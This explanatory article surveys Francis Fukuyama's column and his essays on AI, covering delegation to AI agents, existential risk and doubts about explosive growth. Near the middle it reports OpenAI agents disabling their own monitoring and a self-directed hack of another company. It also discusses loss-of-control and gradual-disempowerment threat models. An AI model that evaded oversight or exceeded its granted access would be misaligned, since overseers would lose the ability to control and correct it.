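# Frankly Fukuyama: Francis Fukuyama's column and its arguments about artificial intelligence

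## The column and the political ideas behind it

"Frankly Fukuyama" is the opinion column of Francis Fukuyama, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). It began at *American Purpose*, an online magazine he founded, and continues at *Persuasion*, an online magazine that Yascha Mounk founded and edits. The column usually covers democracy, government and foreign policy. Since 2025, Fukuyama has also written several times at *Persuasion* about artificial intelligence. He argues that people will delegate too much authority to machines, doubts that superhuman intelligence would bring explosive economic growth, and wants a public regulator for the technology.

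Fukuyama is a political scientist who had some experience of technology policy before he wrote about AI. The Freeman Spogli Institute's biography *Francis Fukuyama* (2025) lists posts at the RAND Corporation and on the US State Department's policy planning staff, and a seat on the President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2004. Much of the reasoning in his AI essays comes from his work in those years.

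### From American Purpose to Persuasion

American Purpose launched in October 2020, so the column cannot be older than that. The launch announcement, carried by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *American Purpose* (2020), promised support for liberal democracy at home and attention to its authoritarian challengers abroad, and listed science and technology among the magazine's wider interests. By late 2023, American Purpose's page of Fukuyama's writing included pieces on the war between Israel and Hamas, attitudes in Kazakhstan towards Russia, the position of civil servants whose elected leader wants to "burn it all down", and "vetocracy", Fukuyama's word for a system in which too many groups can block a decision.

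Between about May and July 2024, the magazine American Purpose announced that its editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Gedmin, was leaving to run a broadcasting network on an interim basis, asked readers to help secure its future, and then announced "a new beginning". The move to Persuasion came between that summer and May 2025, by which time Fukuyama was calling the column part of "American Purpose at Persuasion". Persuasion's staff told readers that "Frankly Fukuyama" would be a separate category with its own emails. Fukuyama also writes for Persuasion's main mailing list, so not all his essays there are part of the column.

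Fukuyama introduced the *Frankly Fukuyama* podcast on 5 May 2025 as a companion to the column. The first guest was Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Most episodes are interviews of roughly half an hour to an hour. A few are solo talks of five to twelve minutes, some of them spoken versions of columns. Guests do not always share Fukuyama's views. In December 2025 the computer security expert Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued that AI's threat to computer security is far more urgent than the "existential" threats many people fear, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Fukuyama had discussed existential threats on the podcast five months earlier.

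The columns are short and conversational, and they tend to start from something Fukuyama has seen or someone he knows. One on AI opens with a college friend who has always admired "very smart" people, by which the friend means people who are good at mathematics and rich. In another, Fukuyama complains about an Instagram feed full of building collapses that never happened. He explains how global markets favour a few stars through the story of a friend's daughter, a fine cellist, who auditioned for the Richmond Symphony and found several hundred others competing for the chair. He rarely uses footnotes or data, and argues from analogy and from what he has learned by studying governments. This makes his arguments easy to follow but sometimes hard to test.

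### The pieces on artificial intelligence

An AI agent (the adjective is "agentic") is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, with little or no human approval of each step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work.

The main pieces, with two podcast episodes and an interview that belong with them, are these:

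- 17 April 2023: *AI, Technology, and Equality*, at American Purpose, on whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates or turn out to be an equalizer.
- 1 August 2023: *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, an interview by Mathilde Fasting of the Norwegian think tank Civita, which American Purpose republished. It covers deepfakes, manipulation and surveillance.
- After October 2023: *Economies of Scale, Part I: Artificial Intelligence*, which starts from Adam Smith's pin factory and treats generative AI as a new case of the advantages of size. Two further parts deal with the division of labor and with concentrated power.
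- June 2025: *Delegation and Destruction*, on the danger of giving AI agents authority to act. RealClearBooks listed it on 16 June.
- 21 July 2025: *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, the podcast version of that essay.
- Autumn 2025: *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, on why smarter machines may not produce explosive growth. The podcast version followed on 7 November.
- 11 December 2025: the podcast interview with Stamos, which Persuasion's episode list titles "Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI".
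- August 2026: "We Need an AI Regulator", a call for public control of the technology, which Persuasion's readers were debating by the middle of the month.

Before 2025, Fukuyama wrote about AI mainly as a matter of jobs, truth and corporate size. His later essays take up larger claims about the technology and draw on three older ideas.

### The end of history

The best known of these is also the one people most often get wrong. Fukuyama uses "history" as the German philosopher Hegel did, to mean a long contest between ideas about how people should govern themselves. The 1989 essay "The End of History?" proposed that liberal democracy with a market economy had won this contest and had no remaining rival that could serve people better. Countries would either converge on that model or, as Jacobin's interview *Francis Fukuyama* (2026) summarizes the claim, "drift into dysfunction".

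In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), the podcaster Joseph Walker put two common misreadings of the thesis to Fukuyama: that it predicted democracy everywhere within a short time and, worse in Walker's view, that it predicted an end to significant events. Fukuyama agreed that the complaints never stop and said he had learned to shut them out. He has also described how the thesis could fail. If in another fifty years China were the leading power, as the United States once was, and everybody wanted to emulate it, the liberal democratic model would have lost. "We're halfway there, I must say," Fukuyama added, citing the failures of American democracy as well as China's success.

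Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy would win partly because it provides material comfort, but also because it gives every citizen equal standing. This satisfies people's desire to have others recognize their worth, which he calls by the Greek word *thymos*. The "Last Man" of the 1992 title, a figure from Nietzsche, is the person who has comfort and security but no ideas worth dying for. Fukuyama applies this psychology to the debate about AI. When Walker described a future in which machines do all the valuable work and the state pays everyone an income, Fukuyama replied that people draw their dignity from work and would resent being paid merely for existing.

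The thesis has always allowed for technological change. Fukuyama told Walker that history could end only if technology also stopped developing, because new technology changes which political systems are viable. In the nineteenth century, large-scale industry concentrated power and strengthened central government. The internet spread power out, as its early enthusiasts hoped, but in Fukuyama's account it went too far and destroyed the authoritative sources that gave citizens a common set of facts. AI is the next technology in this sequence, so Fukuyama has good reason to follow it closely, even though his main subject is democracy.

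Walker asked Fukuyama to imagine asking a secret superintelligence at OpenAI whether there is something better than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it unlikely to get the answer right. He argued that political intelligence depends on context in a way that mathematical intelligence does not. What works in China may not work in India, and what works in one Indian state may fail in another. Good leaders also draw on life experience that a computer would struggle to extract and weigh. And if the machine recommended handing power to smart machines or smart oligarchs, he said, the people who hold power now would refuse. Fukuyama expects political systems to continue developing by trial and error. He based this on his view of how politics works and offered no evidence about what AI systems can do. He allowed that a machine might arrive at something useful over many attempts.

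### State, law and accountability

In his end-of-history thesis, Fukuyama named the best form of government but did not explain how a country builds it. He turned to that problem after state authority collapsed in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Francis Fukuyama's New Memoir Traces Five Decades of Political Thought* (2026). He then wrote two long volumes, *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), in which he describes three parts of a working political order: a capable state, which can enforce its rules and deliver services across its territory; the rule of law, which binds the rulers themselves; and accountability, which makes rulers answer to the public, in modern democracies mainly through elections. These parts are in tension. A strong state without the other two is a dictatorship, while a weak state cannot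 carry out what voters ask of it, even with courts and elections.

Fukuyama thinks Americans neglect state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions through competent and accountable officials. In an interview with Ian Bremmer for GZERO Media, he complained that "way too many rules" now stop the country from building anything. He also sees a political danger in this, because voters who watch their government fail to deliver start to look for a leader who promises to ignore procedure.

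Fukuyama's preferred remedy is to give officials more discretion, within limits. In the Walker interview he summarized a 2013 article, which argues that how much authority a bureaucracy should have depends on the ability of its staff. Economists with doctorates staff the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so the government can safely leave a great deal to their judgment. Airport security screeners have much less training, and simple rules suit them better. Fukuyama calls the conservative objection that unelected officials already decide too much "180 degrees wrong". He says that thousands of pages of regulations constrain officials even when they buy a desk.

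The objection still has some force, because an official with wide discretion is harder for voters to control, and Fukuyama has spent much of his career on that tension. His answer relies on law. In an October 2025 podcast episode, he defended Congress's long-standing limits on a president's power to fire federal officials, arguing that they protect expertise and keep bodies like the Federal Reserve out of politics. Fukuyama applies the same framework in his AI essays when he asks how much authority people should give a machine, and it explains why he looks to a public agency to control the companies that build these machines.

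### Our Posthuman Future

Fukuyama's first long treatment of a dangerous technology, *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), was about biotechnology. It grew out of a study group on new technologies that he led in Washington in the 1990s. The group examined both information technology and biotechnology, and Fukuyama came away thinking that biotechnology would matter more. According to the newsletter interview *My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy*, he described the information revolution at the time as "benign" and thought the gravest threat from biotechnology was "the possibility that it will alter human nature".

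Fukuyama argues that human rights rest on an idea of what a human being is. In the book he calls the basis of human dignity "Factor X", a bundle of traits that together set humans apart. Gene editing that passes to descendants could change those traits in some families and not in others. Rich parents might separate their children from the rest by biology as well as by schooling and money. Liberalism and democracy both assume that people are equal, so a society that came to believe in different classes of human being would have trouble keeping either.

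A second strand concerns control. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to remake people with propaganda and labor camps, and Fukuyama thinks they failed because human nature resisted. Drugs or genetic changes that made people more compliant might succeed.

Walker asked how this forecast had held up. Fukuyama admitted that the internet had disrupted politics far more than he expected, but still called the challenge from biotechnology "more fundamental", since it could alter human nature, whereas information technology alters only behaviour. He said it "may be true in the long run" that biotechnology would be more consequential than information technology in general. When Walker asked directly whether biotechnology or AI was more likely to bring about a posthuman future, Fukuyama said it was "hard to know" and suggested a combination, with computers and human brains gradually merging. So the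 interview does not show that he firmly ranks biotechnology above AI.

Fukuyama called general-purpose AI "really, really big" and worried about its speed because institutions always adapt to new technology after a delay. He refused to forecast much beyond that, comparing the task to asking Thomas Edison to list the future uses of electricity. He was also unwilling to treat a machine as a person just because it behaves like one. A chatbot can produce the words of anger or gratitude without feeling either, and Fukuyama called the idea that a large enough computer will become conscious one of the biggest unproven assumptions there is. He singled out the question of power, and whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions about other people, saying "I suspect we probably will."

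### AI risk before 2025

Little of this appears in the earlier record. In the 2023 interview with Fasting, an audience member asked whether AI would speed up democratic decline. Fukuyama said that deepfakes would make it hard to trust anything online, and that the targeted persuasion already common on social media would become smarter and harder to detect. On surveillance, he pointed to China's social credit system but noted that people there had protested against the zero-Covid policy despite it. He proposed modest remedies, chiefly technology that certifies where a digital file came from. Neither extinction nor machines escaping human control came up.

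The frightening passages of that interview are about biology. Fukuyama described a researcher who had downloaded the genetic code of a monkeypox virus and used it to create a new and possibly more virulent variant. He pointed out that inspectors and satellites can watch a nuclear program, but a gene-editing laboratory is harder to monitor because it fits inside a shipping container.

*Economies of Scale, Part III* supports the same reading. It lists disasters that Fukuyama considers "entirely plausible": a cyberattack on national infrastructure, an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, a deadlier pandemic, the eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano, and the use of a biological or nuclear weapon. AI is not on the list, but it appears a few paragraphs later as a force that intensifies the trend towards large scale. The omission is weaker evidence than a stated view, and it does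 not show that Fukuyama had considered and rejected the existential argument.

By June 2025 his assessment had changed. *Delegation and Destruction* begins, "As I've learned more about what the future of AI might look like ..." It first describes the danger from 2023, fake videos that reduce trust in institutions. The new danger concerns the authority that people will give AI agents.

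## The danger of delegating authority to AI agents

In *Delegation and Destruction*, Fukuyama distinguishes two ways AI could do harm. The first, which is already happening, is misuse by people who intend the harm. His Instagram feed included fake videos of "MAGA celebrities explaining how wrong they were", and he also lists emptied bank accounts and cyberattacks on basic infrastructure.

The second danger arises when ordinary organizations, without any malicious intent, give AI agents authority to act and then cannot control what the agents do. Fukuyama calls this a real existential threat to humanity. He introduced the podcast version with the line "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines". Podcast guest Alex Stamos ranked computer security above existential threats, in effect saying that misuse deserves more worry.

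### Why organizations delegate

Fukuyama's reasoning comes from the study of management. Leaders of a large organization don't have the knowledge or time to make every decision, so they must leave some to subordinates, who may make choices the leaders would not have made. In a passage that a reader quoted back to him at Persuasion, Fukuyama writes that there is "no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control". AI agents are a new kind of subordinate, and competition will tempt people to give them more and more authority. Each extension of that authority reduces human control, though it may not look dangerous on its own.

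The reader, who runs a company, replied that this trade-off is "the entire enchilada" of leadership and suggested a short book of high-level rules for AI, "a sort of Ten Commandments". Such rules would help with cases their writers foresaw, but a person or machine would still have to interpret them in every other case.

Fukuyama has thought about delegation since the late 1990s, when people in Silicon Valley expected the internet to do away with bosses. He told Walker that he and a RAND colleague, Abe Shulsky, visited army bases to see whether the army could learn anything from companies with flat hierarchies. They decided that it could not, because it already understood delegation. After Vietnam it had borrowed a doctrine called *Auftragstaktik* from the German military, under which generals set only the broad aim and leave as much as possible to the lowest level of command. The second lieutenant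 attacking a village knows what is happening there, unlike the general a hundred kilometres behind.

Fukuyama saw the same principle at Toyota, where any assembly-line worker who noticed a defect could pull a cord to stop the whole line. He traces the reason to a 1945 article in which, by his summary, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that 99 percent of the useful information in an economy is local.

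Delegation is also a recurring subject in Fukuyama's writing on government. His *Valuing the Deep State Part IV* (2022) is subtitled "Why Delegation is Necessary". In April 2025, two months before the AI essay, he gave a seminar on delegation at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. According to the center's summary, *Rethinking Bureaucracy* (2025), he proposed that performance follows an "inverse-U curve", rising as officials gain enough autonomy to use what they know and falling when they have so much that they escape control. The best level of autonomy depends on state capacity.

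Fukuyama thinks the American government delegates too little authority, though he fears that AI agents will be given too much. "Most dysfunctional organisations are ones that don't delegate enough authority," he told Walker. The two positions are hard to reconcile under his own rule that authority should grow with the ability of the staff, because every improvement in AI agents would then be a reason to give them more. But an economist at the Federal Reserve is also bound by professional standards and a legal mandate, and misconduct would end her career. The rule assumes that staff have such constraints, and an AI agent could match her skill without having any of them.

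### A human subordinate and an AI agent

Economists call the difficulty of controlling subordinates the principal–agent problem. A principal gives an agent a task and must get the agent to serve the principal's interests without being able to watch everything the agent does. "Agent" in this older sense means anyone who acts for another.

Suppose a hospital director wants to cut the cost of supplies by a tenth and gives the job to a purchasing officer. She lets him choose what to buy because, unlike her, he knows which gloves tear and which supplier delivers late. He could abuse this freedom by favouring a friend's company, or reach the target by buying the gloves that tear. She can audit his orders, insist on signing the large ones herself, and dismiss him. She also relies on the shame he would feel if he left the nurses short, though she did nothing to create it.

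Suppose she gives the same instruction to an AI agent with access to the ordering system. It compares every supplier within minutes and reaches the target, partly by cancelling the emergency stock, because no record explained why the hospital kept it. The director might catch the mistake if she approved each order herself, but that would take up most of the time she hoped to save. If she lets the agent order without her approval, she won't find out that the stock is missing until the next emergency.

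The comparison holds so far. Whether she delegates to a person or a machine, the principal knows less than her subordinate about what is going on, her instructions leave things out, and closer supervision takes away the benefit of delegating. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis calls delegating to a machine "neither inherently wise nor inherently reckless" and argues that, as with people, whether it is wise depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable.

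The comparison is weaker on loyalty. Audits and punishments are only part of what keeps officials in line. According to CDDRL's summary of Fukuyama's seminar, trust, shared values and education are just as important. Training may give an AI agent dispositions that work somewhat like professional norms, but the director cannot judge them from references or years of working together, as she would with a person. On the other hand, the software has no friend in the glove trade to favor.

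Sanctions also give the director much less control over an agent than over an employee. She can switch the agent off, but it has no salary or reputation to lose. Someone else has to answer for the damage it causes, whether the director, the hospital or the company that sold it.

An AI agent's mistakes can do more damage than a person's because the agent works faster and many hospitals can use copies of it. A monthly audit is enough for a purchasing officer who places a few dozen orders a week, but an agent could place thousands before the first audit. An officer's error also stays in one hospital, whereas a thousand hospitals using the same model might all cancel their emergency stock in the same week, and none could borrow from a neighbour. Copying also makes errors easier to fix, because the company can correct every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining a thousand officers.

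Hayek's reason for delegating also applies less well to machines. The lieutenant has authority because he can see the village. An AI agent in an office has only the information that somebody has recorded or that its sensors pick up, which is often less than the people around it know. Its main attraction is that it saves time, and a manager who is short of time has little left to check its work.

### Whether the argument reaches extinction

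Fukuyama gives good reason to expect that organizations will lose some control over their AI agents. This would become an existential threat only if the losses added up across society and people could not reverse them. Extinction would also require agents outside human control to cause everyone's death.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how competition would make the losses add up. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. Once machines do the work more cheaply, managers and officials who insist on keeping people involved will lose out to those who do not. Citizens might turn to the state for protection, but companies that profit from the change would use their growing wealth to influence it. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence,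 which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe even though it requires no sudden takeover. Fukuyama's use of "existential" is defensible in that sense. Like his argument, the paper's is a theoretical argument about incentives.

Competition does not always push people to delegate early. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, spent more than a decade developing its technology before opening a fully driverless service to the public, and its first deployments were limited to mapped areas of suburban Phoenix, with safety drivers in the cars. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads, according to Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*. Waymo had a strong reason to wait because crashes are easy to see and to blame on the company. There is less pressure to wait before delegating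 purchasing decisions or report drafting to AI agents, because mistakes in that work are harder to trace.

Skorburg thinks companies have released agents based on language models that are very capable but unreliable. The gap between capability and reliability makes an AI takeover unlikely for now. Skorburg worries more that people will close the gap by rebuilding their work around the agents. That would also make delegation hard to undo, because an office may no longer employ anyone who can do the job without them.

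*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft written for a future scenario report, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. The hospital director has handed over decisions, but she can still take them back. People lose control for good only if they also hand over trust, by coming to depend on the good behaviour of systems they could no longer stop. The need to delegate explains why people hand over decisions, but it does not by itself explain why they would lose the power to take them back.

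Reclaiming a decision may not help when the decision concerns weapons. A reader at Persuasion pointed out that no president has time to gather a cabinet and debate options when hypersonic missiles or a drone swarm are attacking, and concluded that governments will program their responses in advance. Fukuyama also suspects that people will delegate such decisions. A war that escalates this way could kill enormous numbers of people before anyone intervened, even if no machine was malicious. To argue that such a war would cause human extinction, Fukuyama would need premises about the weapons and the course of the war that go beyond a theory of delegation.

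### Jerry Kaplan's objections

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford about the social effects of AI, replied to Fukuyama in the comments at Persuasion. He accepted that poorly managed agents "could cause a lot of damage" but called the talk of an existential threat "a wild exaggeration". He warned that most people who read the headline would think of science fiction in which AI comes alive and exterminates humanity.

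Kaplan's main objection is that AI is a tool that does not want anything and cannot go "rogue" in the usual sense, although it can make serious mistakes, such as a self-driving car running somebody over. In Kaplan's view, the real danger comes from the people who use it. Kaplan wrote that China and Russia are probably already using it against the United States, but that defenders can use the same technology and the attacker does not necessarily have the advantage.

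He also thought Fukuyama had believed too much of what AI companies say about themselves. He argued that language models do not reason in the conventional sense and that progress had slowed. Agents, he said, were "pretty much nowhere yet", able perhaps to add an appointment to a calendar, and would take 10 to 20 years to mature and find their place in organizations. In his view, "only a fool" would let one sign contracts or make arbitrary financial commitments, and society would have plenty of time to test agents first.

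The objection that AI systems don't want anything weakens Fukuyama's argument less than it seems to. The agent that cancelled the hospital's emergency stock wanted nothing, but it had authority and an incomplete instruction, and nobody was checking it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, starts from Kaplan's premise and arrives close to Fukuyama's conclusion. He denies that AI systems are devious or have agendas of their own, but he considers it "a really bad idea" to let systems carry out plans written by language models, because the output is unpredictable. He compares the practice to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog in the hope that it will clear the yard. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, whoever attached the trimmer is at fault.

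Kaplan and Fukuyama disagree more deeply about how people will behave. Kaplan trusts people to wait until agents are reliable before giving them authority, while Fukuyama expects competition to make people impatient.

Kaplan was right about the state of the technology in 2025. In January 2026, Newport wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the year had "failed to become the Year of the AI Agent". But the forecast of 10 to 20 years soon looked far too long. By October 2026 agents were repairing and migrating software inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's models had earlier carried out a self-directed hack of another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that month that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and that it had no satisfying explanation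 for this behaviour. Kaplan had expected a long period of testing before anyone gave agents real authority, but OpenAI was still testing its agents while delegating authority to them.

Kaplan restated his case that same month when Claire Lehmann interviewed him for the magazine Quillette, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). "Doomer" is the common label for people who expect AI to end very badly. Kaplan dismissed the idea that AI systems will realize they are being exploited and wipe out humanity as "complete and absolute nonsense". He called the public debate a "clown show" and wanted it to concentrate on near and obvious risks.

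Kaplan's tone had changed on agents, however. In Lehmann's summary of his view, chatbots are like a dog that can bark but cannot bite, whereas agents are "another matter". His worries now included cybersecurity and product liability. Liability bears directly on delegation because a court can punish a company even though nobody can usefully punish its software. Kaplan still rejects predictions of human extinction, but the scenario he rejects, in which machines awaken and rebel, differs from Fukuyama's.

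### Agents loyal to their users

In another reply at Persuasion, an advocate of middleware accepted that delegation is "the central problem in AI" and proposed a remedy. Middleware is independent software that lets users of a social media platform choose who filters and ranks what they see. Fukuyama has long supported it too.

The commenter objects that a company which builds, owns and runs an AI agent has its own interests. An assistant that books travel, for instance, might steer its user towards hotels that pay the company. The user is supposed to be the agent's principal, but the agent also serves the company. The commenter wants an open market in personal AI agents that owe their loyalty to the user, perhaps with a fiduciary's legal duty to put a client's interests first. New kinds of auditors would check that the agents deserve this trust. Each agent would negotiate with other agents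 on its user's behalf over what they do and what data they share. The commenter compares the arrangement to democracy, with its checks and balances.

The proposal deals well with divided loyalty, which Fukuyama's trade-off between autonomy and control leaves aside, but it does much less to resolve the trade-off itself. A perfectly loyal agent can still misunderstand what its user wants, and it will save little time if it has to ask before every step. Competition would also still push users to delegate more, since a user who lets an agent bargain freely may get the better flight or the cheaper loan before a more cautious user has read the offer. Most users could not tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, so they would have to rely on the auditors, who would need the skill to test the agents and independence from the companies that sell them.

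## Whether superintelligence would bring explosive growth

Fukuyama expects people to trust AI agents with far too much, but he has only modest hopes for the technology's economic effects. In his column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (8 October 2025), he responds to people who think superintelligent machines could make rich economies grow by 10, 15 or even 20 percent a year. Growth of 2 to 3 percent counts as substantial today.

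Fukuyama leaves open whether such machines are possible. He mentions the objection that language models lack what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called "abduction", the speculative leap behind a real discovery, and says he is in no position to judge it. The objection has since lost some force. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that models could hardly program four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading AI firms, and that they had made similar gains in mathematics, physics and biology. Fukuyama's argument doesn't depend on whether the objection is right, because he goes on to assume that AGI will arrive.

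### Intelligence as one input among many

In the podcast version of the column, Fukuyama says that "intelligence is only one of many inputs necessary to sustain economic growth". A machine may design a better product, for example, but somebody still has to make it. A bakery with plenty of flour and one small oven can bake more bread only if it gets another oven, which economists would call the binding constraint. Fukuyama thinks that people already have more brainpower between them than ever before, so adding more would be like buying the bakery more flour.

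Fukuyama starts with the planet's limits, writing that the earth could not support eight billion people at an American standard of living. If the Chinese, European and American economies all grew by 10 percent a year, they "would soon run out of everything", including farmland, water and energy.

Fukuyama also thinks it is hard to turn a design into a product. Designers have to try something, watch it fail and change it, because he believes no amount of intelligence can simulate how objects will behave in the material world. He thinks two decades of software have misled people about this. Google and Meta grew quickly because software is easy to scale, but companies that make physical things reach diminishing returns much sooner. He is impressed by Tesla because it scaled up while making cars.

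The appeal to humanity's total brainpower is weaker than it looks. Growth depends on how much a little more brainpower would add, and some employers pay engineers several times the average wage, which suggests that skilled thought is not plentiful. The claim about simulation is also too strong. Fukuyama himself cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is valuable because its predictions can replace much slow laboratory work. A drug based on one of those predictions still has to go through trials in patients. Simulation can therefore shorten trial and error but not end it, and the amount saved will vary by industry.

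### The arithmetic of fast growth

An economy that grows at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The last column below shows how much the materials used per unit of output would have to fall each year to keep total use of materials flat.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 30 years | Fall in materials per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.8 times | 2.0% a year |
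| 10% | 7.3 | 17 times | 9.1% a year |
| 20% | 3.8 | 237 times | 16.7% a year |

Output can double without a doubling of material inputs, because national accounts measure output by value rather than weight. A better medicine may contain no more material than a worse one, and a phone replaces a camera, a map and a radio. Fukuyama would be right if every unit of output kept needing the same land, metal and energy, since nobody could supply seventeen times today's farmland.

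The table shows how hard that would be if the economy grew quickly. World energy use per unit of output has fallen by only about 1 to 2 percent a year in recent decades. Efficiency gains at that pace offset much of the extra demand from 2 percent growth but very little of it from 10 percent growth. Fast growth would have to come mainly from things that use few materials, or it would require a much larger supply of energy and metal.

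China showed after 1980 that a large country can grow by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades. It adopted methods that richer countries had already developed, and it consumed enormous amounts of coal, steel and cement. The richest countries have no more advanced economies to copy, but people who expect explosive growth think AI would supply new methods as fast as China adopted existing ones.

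### The case for explosive growth

The research group Forethought takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously. Its report *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a future abundant enough to give everyone a life "that today's billionaires would envy". An admirer's summary, *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, describes the thesis as "staggeringly fast economic growth" along with many new technologies and dangers.

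The usual argument for explosive growth relies on reinvestment. In an ordinary economy, a firm can buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. If AI and robots can do the work, this limit disappears. A society could spend part of its output on robots, mines and power plants, then use them to build more.

The growth rate would depend on how long the whole stock of machines took to copy itself. If that took five years, the economy would grow by about 15 percent a year. If AI researchers improved the machines until it took three, growth would rise to about 26 percent. Economists call growth superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* makes superexponential growth one of its main arguments.

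The same work answers the worry about finite resources by pointing to space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that seized resources in space would have vast room to grow. This is a good reply to the claim that growth must soon stop permanently, but it is less relevant to the next decade or two, because people or robots would first have to build the rockets and solar collectors with metal and energy from the earth.

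Robots also weaken Fukuyama's argument about mines and factories. They could work poorer ores, recycle more, and turn seawater into fresh water, given enough energy. But a new copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and much of that time goes to studies, financing and permits, which faster digging would not shorten.

### What could hold growth back

Economists have long known that sectors where productivity rises slowly can hold back an economy even when other sectors are improving quickly. William Baumol's example was the string quartet, which still needs four players and takes as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. As other things get cheaper, such work takes up a larger share of spending.

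Suppose that half of all spending goes on things AI can supply, and that their output grows by 50 percent a year while everything else grows by 2 percent. The economy grows by 26 percent in the first year. But AI's products keep getting cheaper, and unless people want ever more of them, they will account for a shrinking share of spending. Once that share falls to a twentieth, the economy grows by only 4.4 percent a year, although the machines are improving as fast as before. If people keep spending half their income on AI's products, growth stays high.

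Explosive growth therefore depends in large part on whether people will accept more of what machines make in place of what remains scarce, such as a house in a city they like or another person's attention. It also depends on how much work robots leave undone. Believers in explosive growth expect robots to leave very little, and if they are right, Baumol's problem mostly goes away.

Some of the doubters are enthusiasts for growth. In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who greets his readers as fellow supporters of progress and abundance, wrote that "the economic argument isn't great" for a scenario called AI 2040, even for someone who accepts its technological assumptions. Amodei calls the coming systems "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but according to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he also grants that intelligence is not magic and cannot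 override the laws of nature.

Adoption also takes time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but did not behave like a separate species. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the motors. Sebastian Mallaby applies similar reasoning to AI companies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. A laboratory may have the world's best model and still struggle to get companies, governments or armies to use it.

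Growth statistics can't settle the dispute yet. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow safely by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compared this forecast with growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth fell short of the forecast, averaging a little over 2 percent a year even though smartphones and cloud computing arrived during that period.

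This should caution anyone who predicts growth from rising computing power, but it doesn't test what would happen if machines could replace most workers, since no such machines existed. Current growth figures are hard to interpret for other reasons. A strong quarter may reflect spending on data centers rather than the work their computers do. Growth may also be weak in a quarter because companies are still paying to reorganize.

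### Why carrying out a policy is the hardest part

Fukuyama's political argument is stronger than his material one. He attended a presentation where an engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good city water system looks like.

Other people stop them from building it. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, and the water authority's unionized workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation. Shopkeepers object to months of torn-up streets. The finance minister can't raise taxes and has other priorities. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and use violence against anyone who gets in their way.

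AI could help a great deal in identifying a problem like this, for instance by using years of pressure readings to find leaks, and in finding a solution, such as a cheaper network of pipes. Carrying out the plan means persuading, compensating or defeating the people who would lose from it. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand the opposition but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

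Fukuyama teaches this part of government, and says he and his colleagues have spent a decade and a half training public leaders to carry out policy. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's announcement of a course on infrastructure projects, he calls the subject "critical both to economic growth and to democratic legitimacy". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly doubt that AI will free government from its human difficulties, and argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

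Still, "no way" goes too far. Part of the opposition is about money, and cheaper pipes would mean a smaller bill. A city with a fast-growing economy could afford to compensate the workers who lose their jobs, and an AI agent might even work out the terms street by street. The water mafia is a harder case because its income depends on the system staying bad, so somebody with authority has to confront it. But Fukuyama expects people to give machines authority over other decisions, so he needs to explain why they would withhold it here.

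A reader of the column objected that politics changes. The reader argued that people who see on the internet how much better others live will eventually force their governments to act, and that investors push change through when they see a profit. The reader's example was American green energy, which has kept growing under a government that denies climate change.

Resistance also varies by country, so a country where few people can block a project might build the mines and power plants that others refuse. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* takes seriously the idea that a single country could produce more than all the others together. Fukuyama's water example is a good reason to expect very uneven growth, but it does not show that growth will be slow everywhere.

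### Mounk on the "AI denialists"

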